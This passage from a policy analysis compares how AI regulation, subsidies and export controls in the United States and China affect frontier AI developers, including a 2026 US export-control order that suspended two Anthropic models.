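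The disadvantage comes only from the fixed part of the cost. If half of the larger company's €2 million scaled with its budget, the smaller company would pay just over €1 million. That is about 10% of its budget, which is still a heavy burden but about half what it would be if the whole cost were fixed.

The best-known evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, cite a paper covering 61 countries which found that profits fell by 8% on average, and sales by 2%, at companies heavily exposed to EU markets. Small technology companies suffered more than the average, while large IT service providers had no significant decline, as one would expect from fixed costs. The law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so not all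 the affected companies were European, and a developer could not escape it simply by moving to California.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies its main duties only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. For a company just above that revenue line, a $2 million cost would be about 0.4% of annual revenue. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to almost any organization that handles personal data, with only limited relief for small ones, so its effect on small technology companies is a poor guide to the effect of a law like California's.

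A threshold gives companies close to it a reason to stay below it, or at least to pay lawyers to work out which side they are on. Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that uncertainty about rules discourages investment more consistently than the rules themselves, especially in smaller firms. Compute thresholds also go out of date as algorithms improve. A law based only on each model's compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

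Compliance costs on this scale cannot explain who is at the frontier today. A company with a €10 million budget could not train a frontier model under any law. For a company that could, €2 million in compliance costs is less than 2% of the cost of even a $140 million training run. The stronger argument is that fixed costs hurt companies earlier, when a potential frontier developer still has twenty employees. That is plausible, but there is little data on such companies, and most start-ups fail for other reasons.

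### Do large companies want more rules or fewer?

If rules hurt small competitors most, we might expect large companies to ask for them. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, makes this argument using the old theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they profited from selling it illegally. In AI, the R Street Institute casts safety advocates as the sincere Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers, who gain when expensive rules keep rivals out.

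The theory explains why a developer might want strict rules, but the R Street Institute offers little evidence that any developer has obtained them. The institute describes a market that is still competitive, in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. It sees this competition as the motive for capture, but the competition also means that the large developers have not shut out their rivals so far, whatever they have been asking for.

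Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about industry influence in the United States. For Wei and colleagues, a law counts as regulatory capture only if it is bad and companies helped shape it. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others.

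In Wei and colleagues' 17 expert interviews, agenda-setting came up in 15 and lobbying of lawmakers in 13. Companies can set the agenda by spreading the idea that regulation is harmful, steering attention toward some risks and away from others, or setting the standards and measurements that officials later adopt. Ten interviews covered influence over academic research, and nine covered companies' control of information that the government needs. Much of this influence never appears in a lobbying register, but registered lobbying has also grown. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry organizations hiring 85% of them.

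Seventeen interviews are enough to identify ways companies influence policy, but they cannot measure how much policy has changed as a result. None of the experts came from industry, and the number who mentioned a mechanism does not show how strong it is. Still, the public record gives the experts' view some support. Wei and colleagues note that companies fought regulation of general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act. In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 safety bill that applied only to very expensive models and so would have spared their small rivals. Their opposition is unexpected if they want rules that protect them from newcomers.

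Companies also change their positions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. His first position seems to fit the R Street Institute's theory, and his second the experts' fears. Accusations of capture also deserve some suspicion because, as Wei and colleagues note, companies and investors often make them when it suits their interests.

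If the experts are right, comparisons between countries become harder to interpret. A country with large AI companies also has a large lobby against strict AI rules, while a country with few such companies can regulate AI with little political opposition. Strict rules and a lack of frontier developers would then tend to occur together even if the rules had driven no developers away.

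## The United States: few duties on developers, state support and power over access

The United States has the largest AI companies, and therefore the largest lobby against strict AI rules. Congress has passed no general AI statute. Developers need no license to train a frontier model and normally need no approval to release one. Their duties come mainly from the states, while the federal government offers land, contracts and tax relief. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a single letter to bar all foreigners from two of the country's most capable models, and their developer, Anthropic, switched them off for Americans too.

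### What a developer has to do

Federal law treats an AI company much like any other company, which must not deceive its customers, fix prices or infringe copyright. In 2023 President Biden added a duty specific to AI through an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

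California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has imposed some duties on developers since January 1, 2026. Developers above the law's revenue and compute thresholds must write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident involving the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

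The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic had annualized revenue of $65 billion by the summer of 2026, so that maximum equals about eight minutes of its sales. The duty to publish reports also applies to each model separately, so SB 53 probably did not require reports on the many Claude models of 2026 that fell below its compute threshold. Anthropic publishes long reports on its new models anyway.

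New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires developers to get official approval for a model.

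### Washington against the states

The Trump administration objects to state AI laws mainly because a company might have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Under the Constitution, a federal statute can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress has so far declined to pass such a statute for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

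The president then tried to override state laws without Congress. The administration's main attempts over the following year were an order, a set of recommendations and a policy statement that an agency put out for comment. None of these was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. Two drafts in Congress would have the force of law if they passed.

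| Date | Federal move | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 creates a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and denies some broadband money to states whose laws it considers "onerous" | Binds federal agencies, cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | The White House asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation to Congress |
| June 2026 | A House draft combines duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at developing models | Led to a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed |
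| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposes to treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Proposal for public comment |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators discuss a duty of care, a power to block releases and an override of state laws | Draft without a published text |

The privacy advocacy group EPIC has opposed each of the executive branch's moves, arguing that neither a president nor the FTC can nullify a state law. On the executive order, its legal point is hard to dispute. The order works through lawsuits and money, which can still influence a state that wants to avoid conflict. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending and before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices to the public and, according to EPIC, drops many testing requirements.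 The suits may not be the only reason for the change, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025.

In two other cases, neither of which challenges SB 53, xAI asked courts to block state laws and was initially refused. One is a California law that makes developers disclose what they trained their models on. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state is defending its victory on appeal. The other is a Minnesota law that bans tools that generate fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused an injunction mostly because xAI had waited three months to sue, so the decision does little to clarify how much states may regulate.

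Congress has dozens of AI bills before it (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most developed attempt at a bargain comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who wrote the June draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover these same areas, so the bill's wording matters a great deal for both. In November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would override only weaker state laws. That version's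 prospects improve when Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

The Senate draft goes further. According to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block an unsafe release, though the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. If a similar bill became law, federal rules for frontier models would be stricter than California's current rules.

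### The state with the most investment and the most AI laws

California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). It also received more than three-quarters of American private AI investment in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. This suggests that regulation by itself does not drive AI companies away.

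The comparison is still a weak test of strict regulation. SB 53 was not in force in 2025, and it mostly requires large developers to publish or report things that several of them already wrote down. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Moving to Texas would also do little to help a developer avoid the law, because it would still want Californian customers, and serving them could keep it under Californian law. A statute that was much more expensive to comply with might have a different effect. California does show that a state can impose some binding duties on frontier developers without losing its position, at least where investors, staff and former colleagues are already nearby.

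California's large AI industry also helped keep its rules light. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, and the milder SB 53 followed.

### Federal support, instrument by instrument

Most American industrial policy lowers the price of something a developer needs, such as chips or electricity. This affects where the developer locates only if the company has to be close to what it buys.

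Chip subsidies do little to draw AI development to the United States. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor factories and related projects, along with a 25% tax credit that Congress raised to 35% in 2025. TSMC was promised up to $6.6 billion in grants for its factories in Arizona. But a chip made in Arizona can go to a data center in Norway as easily as to one in Texas, and AI researchers don't have to live near the factory. The subsidies are more useful as insurance against a war or blockade around Taiwan, which would otherwise cut off the chip supply of nearly every American developer.

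Permits and energy strongly affect where data centers go. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up their reviews of data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. When developers are short of compute, getting a permit months sooner can decide where a project goes. But federal agencies control only part of the wait, because states, utilities and grid operators handle most connections to the power network. Companies hardly ever move their headquarters for these reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, use data centers in Texas and Indiana but are run from San Francisco.

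Military contracts give a company more reason to stay legally based in the United States, because classified work generally requires cleared American citizens and safeguards against foreign control. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue a year later, so the money alone would not keep a frontier developer in the country. A contract of that size could matter much more to a young company, and it also reassures other customers.

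The US government can also stop buying from a developer. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "any lawful purpose". In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their government work. Anthropic challenged it in court.

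The government has also become a shareholder in the chip manufacturer Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, funded largely by subsidies that Intel was already due to receive. It also obtained the right to buy another 5% at a low price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factories, which gives Intel a reason to keep that majority. Like the chip subsidies, the stake affects AI developers only indirectly, and they would notice its effect only if Intel's factories won far more orders for advanced AI chips.

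Export promotion favors American companies, wherever their customers are. Under another order of July 2025, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign governments complete packages of chips, data centers, models and applications, with help from federal lenders. A developer headquartered in Paris could not expect to lead such a package. The policy depends on foreign buyers trusting American companies to keep supplying them, and the events of June 2026 made that harder.

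The tax code may influence where researchers work more than any of these programs. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of domestic research immediately, but they must spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years. At a 21% tax rate, a profitable company that spends $1 billion on research in California saves $210 million in tax in the first year. The same spending in London saves about $7 million that year, because the company can deduct only half of one year's share in the first year. A loss-making company gets no immediate benefit from either deduction.

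Most of these measures date from 2025. By then, every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, so the measures cannot have created the American lead. They probably help keep data centers and company headquarters in the country, which also keeps them within reach of American law.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

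Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license before it could give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks.

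The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a user's nationality, because an internet address shows only a rough location. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone that night but left its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts. It considered the reported weakness minor and said other public models could do the same things.

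Officials gave a different account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the version given by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the problem, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. In this version, the letter was a last resort. The partner was Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers of compute.

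Individual users and many businesses lost access, including companies whose staff were all American. Some businesses had built Fable 5 into sales systems or programming tools that sent it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find every such connection and check which foreign employees or contractors could use the model through it. The law firm called the order the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

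The timing surprised people who had followed the administration's policy. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days earlier the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth strengthened that suspicion by celebrating the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. Supporters replied that Anthropic had itself described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so it had little basis for objecting when officials believed it. The letter gave no specific reasons, so neither account can be confirmed from it.

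### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for a specified transaction, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. Before the Anthropic letter, it had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

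Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground does not easily justify a ban that also covered Canadians and Britons.

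Both grounds require an export or another transfer that the law covers. When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct some code, a server running the model computes an answer and sends back text. The programmer never receives the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. If the programmer is instead a Canadian living in San Francisco, nothing has to leave the country, so the government needs the rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

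The department's past practice weakens its position in both cases. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt.

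Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that giving access to a model may amount to releasing the technology, because a rival can extract it through distillation. Someone who sends a model enough questions can train another model on the answers, and so acquire some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

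The essay finds a close parallel to distillation in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that people can barely read. An expert can sometimes work backward from object code to the source, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations exclude object code from the rule on deemed exports. It would be strange to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly, especially since the department stated in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

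A narrower theory avoids this problem by treating individual answers, which the user clearly receives, as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks some answers could qualify, such as instructions for certain hacking tools. But the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and most people who ask Fable 5 for help get nothing that resembles controlled technology. This theory could more easily support a requirement to filter certain answers than a ban on all foreign users.

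The government's case is strongest for the model weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export law. A control on the weights would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them directly and to anyone sending a copy abroad, but it would not affect customers. It might also keep foreign researchers from fixing the weakness that worried the government.

Judging by the published arguments, the department probably exceeded its authority when it stopped ordinary foreign users from chatting with Fable 5. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. A legal challenge would still have been hard to win. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a plaintiff would have to argue that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Judges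 are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a suit filed on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. No court has therefore decided whether an answer to a prompt is an export.

### How access returned

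The government eased the order in stages. On June 26, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for that model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations.

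In return for the US lifting its restrictions, Anthropic had to accept terms set out in a letter from Lutnick, which Reuters had seen (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

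Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's commitments in more detail. Anthropic will let officials test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. It will also share information on serious misuse and new safeguards, set aside staff and compute for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic also added a stricter filter to Fable 5, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless programming requests more often.

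These commitments resemble parts of a licensing law because they include testing before release and reports afterward. They go well beyond SB 53, although no legislature voted for them. A statute would also have covered Anthropic's competitors, but these duties came from talks between Anthropic alone and a department that could shut off the company's best product again.

OpenAI received no such public order, but it also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not optimal. The letter to Anthropic gave other developers a good reason to agree to voluntary requests from officials.

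The department issued a broader rule in November, but it covers chips. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

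None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists would settle the dispute over Fable 5. The new license requirement applies mostly to chips, which everyone agrees the department can control, rather than to the answers a model sends back. The rule also formally deleted an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The government therefore has fewer written rules on exporting models than it had in June, but Lutnick's warning that the controls could return still stands.

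### Few rules, much discretion

People in Berlin or Seoul who lost Fable 5 on June 12 had no vote in the decision and no realistic way to appeal it. Their governments could have banned the model at home but could not have ordered Anthropic to keep providing it. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". The Commerce Department could act because Anthropic's leaders, staff and legal seat were in the United States, and because ignoring the letter might have led to prison.

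Anthropic had further reasons to settle. Fortune (2026) cites its federal contracts and, more convincingly, its plan to sell shares to the public. Investors would have worried about buying shares in a company whose best product the government could turn off at any time. The government therefore has the most power over a developer that needs money soon, even if the legal basis for that power would not hold up in court.

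The government has less power over access to capabilities than over access to particular products. Anthropic reported that several older or less capable models could do what had alarmed the government, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. A letter to Anthropic could not stop foreigners from using Kimi. The department also could not cut off only foreigners this time, so much of the harm fell on American customers. If developers build systems to check nationality to prepare for another order, the next one will be easier to impose and will hurt Americans less.

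Some critics expected lasting damage to the American industry. Kahn cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought the order would send Chinese-born researchers back to China and frighten investors. Investor confidence recovered quickly, as Anthropic's record share sale in November showed. There is less evidence about how researchers and foreign customers responded, since they may take years to change jobs or suppliers.

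A developer also could not easily escape such orders by moving abroad. The June letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States, so Anthropic would have needed the department's permission to move them.

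## China: state backing, binding rules and restricted chips

Chinese AI companies also need their government's consent to leave, and those that stay face many more rules than American companies. China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, yet only American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. This suggests that early and close regulation is not enough to keep a country from the frontier, though the strength of that argument depends on what the rules demand and how much other Chinese policies help developers.

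### Getting a chatbot approved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public. By law, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must first assess its security and register its algorithm. In practice, this covers nearly every general chatbot. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) notes that the algorithm register comes from older rules. For generative AI, the CAC also wants the model itself on file, so the developer sends its test results to the CAC's provincial office, which passes them on to Beijing.

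A technical standard from February 2024 sets the pass marks. The developer checks at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It then asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

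After the launch, the company is responsible for what the chatbot writes. It must uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination, protect personal data and handle complaints. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Companies that build an app on an approved model go through a simpler registration process.

The approval process delayed the first developers somewhat. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024 the CAC had approved 302 services, 238 of them that year, so the process has not kept the number of chatbots small.

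### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The CAC published a much stricter draft on April 11, 2023. Three months later, it issued the final text with six other ministries (Cai and Zhu, 2023, *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions*).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covered, along with public services | Exempt until the company offers a service to the public in mainland China |
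| Training data | The company guarantees that data are true and accurate | The company takes effective measures to improve them |
| Illegal output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | No deadline |
| Users | Real-name checks and a ban on profiling | Neither, though other laws may still require checks |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan ($1,400 to $14,000) | No amounts; other laws still apply |

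The first two changes mattered most to developers. Nobody can guarantee that billions of documents are true, so a duty to do so would have made every large model illegal or left the regulator to decide which ones to tolerate. MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* describes the measures as among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history and notes that the exemption also covers systems the public never uses, such as those for medical diagnosis or factories. The dropped fines, listed in Quartz's *China is already softening its strict stance on AI*, were trivial for a company like Alibaba.

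Industry and research institutes had asked for such changes, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks their comments had some influence. Another possible explanation is that the ministries responsible for economic planning, science and industry, which had growth targets to meet, signed the final version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) points to new wording that gives development and security "equal importance".

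### The rules since then

China has kept adding AI rules piece by piece. An official of the state internet information center counted around 20 new AI regulations between June 2025 and September 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and the labels must remain in downloaded files. Platforms must also check for hidden markers and warn users about suspicious content.

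*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes three later measures. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a provision on AI and raises the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. Under rules in effect since July, providers of AI companions must tell users they are talking to a machine and may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. A new version of the government's AI safety framework, published in September, covers agents and the weaknesses of open-source models. According to *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026), the Supreme People's Court also issued 24 articles of guidance that month on liability under existing laws for deepfakes, cloned voices and false statements by chatbots.

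Regulators have enforced the rules, but mildly. In April 2026 the CAC had local authorities act against three popular ByteDance apps, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, for poor labeling. The company received warnings and orders to fix the problem. ByteDance had one of the best Chinese models at the time, and labeling problems in its apps gave it no reason to train the next one more slowly.

### Plans, funds and vouchers

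The state began to support AI long before it regulated chatbots. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to catch up with the leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan had no large budget of its own. The State Council used it to tell ministries, provinces and state banks to favor AI, and local officials could advance their careers by showing results.

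The AI Plus programme of August 2025 is meant to create customers for AI. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential uses by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to public services.

Much of the public money reaches companies through government guidance funds, which usually invest alongside private investors. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman estimated that these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The average was about $19 million per company, which is enough for a start-up but far too little for a frontier developer. Newer funds are more concentrated. The third round of the national chip fund, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and a national AI fund started in early 2025 has 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

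Local governments lower the price of compute. Cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill at a data center. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in 2025. Several provinces have also offered cheap electricity to data centers that use Chinese chips. The central government has a programme to move computing from the crowded east to the west, where power is cheaper. Its target was 300 exaflops of national capacity by 2025, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, and the target included ordinary computing as well as AI.

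Not all of this state support helped. Chinese media reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of newly built AI computing capacity was idle, often because local governments had built data centers in the wrong places or with chips that developers did not want. A voucher for such a center is of little use to a company that needs thousands of good chips in one building.

### How much the state pays

Hardly any of this support appears in China's private investment totals, which rose from $9.3 billion in 2024 (the figure Prabhakar and colleagues give) to $12.4 billion in 2025. If a city halves a data center's electricity bill, for example, the subsidy isn't counted because the city hasn't bought shares. The totals also exclude whatever Alibaba funds from its own profits out of the 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) it plans to spend on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

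In 2025, Bank of America made a broader estimate, forecasting that capital spending on AI in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) from the government. At that upper limit, the state's share would be roughly 57% to 67%, and government spending would be more than four times the private investment total. The comparison with private investment is rough because building a data center and buying a stake in a start-up are different kinds of spending. The state's share could also be half or less, since these figures are forecasts and Chinese budgets do not list AI separately.

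Not every leading developer depended on the state. DeepSeek's money came from its founder's hedge fund, whereas investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Z.ai in March 2025 alone. State support explains the breadth of the Chinese industry better than it explains its best models, which owe at least as much to large internet companies and DeepSeek's founder.

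### How the American chip controls work

The United States has used export controls to stop China from buying advanced chips it could otherwise afford. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real aim is to restrict China's access to advanced AI, and that controlling chips is the means. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC cannot freely supply Huawei. Separate rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

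A chip needs a license if it scores too high on a simple measure:

$$\text{score} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800 under US export rules. The main limit is 4,800, with lower limits for chips that have high performance for their size. The US government repeatedly changed the rules as Nvidia designed new chips for China that stayed just within them.

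| Date | American rule | What happened to chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License for chips with both a high score and fast links to other chips | Nvidia replaced the H100 with the H800, equally fast at AI work but with slower links |
| October 2023 | Link speed no longer matters | H800 sales ended; Nvidia offered the H20, with a score of about 2,400 |
| December 2024 | License for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Huawei lost legal access to the best foreign memory |
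| April 2025 | License for the H20 | Sales stopped; Washington relented in July, but Beijing then discouraged purchases |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Nvidia could apply to sell a chip as fast as the H100 |

The November 2026 rule on rented data centers closed another route to restricted chips, but smuggling remains. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Honest errors could explain some of that difference, but they are unlikely to account for $3 billion of it.

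The change to the H200 rules was a large concession. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so three million would also exceed China's entire present stock of compute. The strength of the controls therefore depends on the administration's next decision on licenses.

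### What satellite pictures of Horinger show

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) provides the best look at what China can build with its own chips. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in the country. Huawei does not publish how many chips it holds, so Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, counted the cooling units on the roofs. The number and size of the units show how much heat they can remove, and therefore roughly how much electricity the chips can use, since nearly all of that electricity turns into heat.

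Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in total, and three of them appeared to be running. In one image, colored traces of the cooling fans' blades suggested that the fans were turning. Based on Huawei's sales over time, and assuming four months between sale and use, Cottier and Bye estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B would have filled the buildings.

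Epoch AI estimates that these chips amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times that capacity. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

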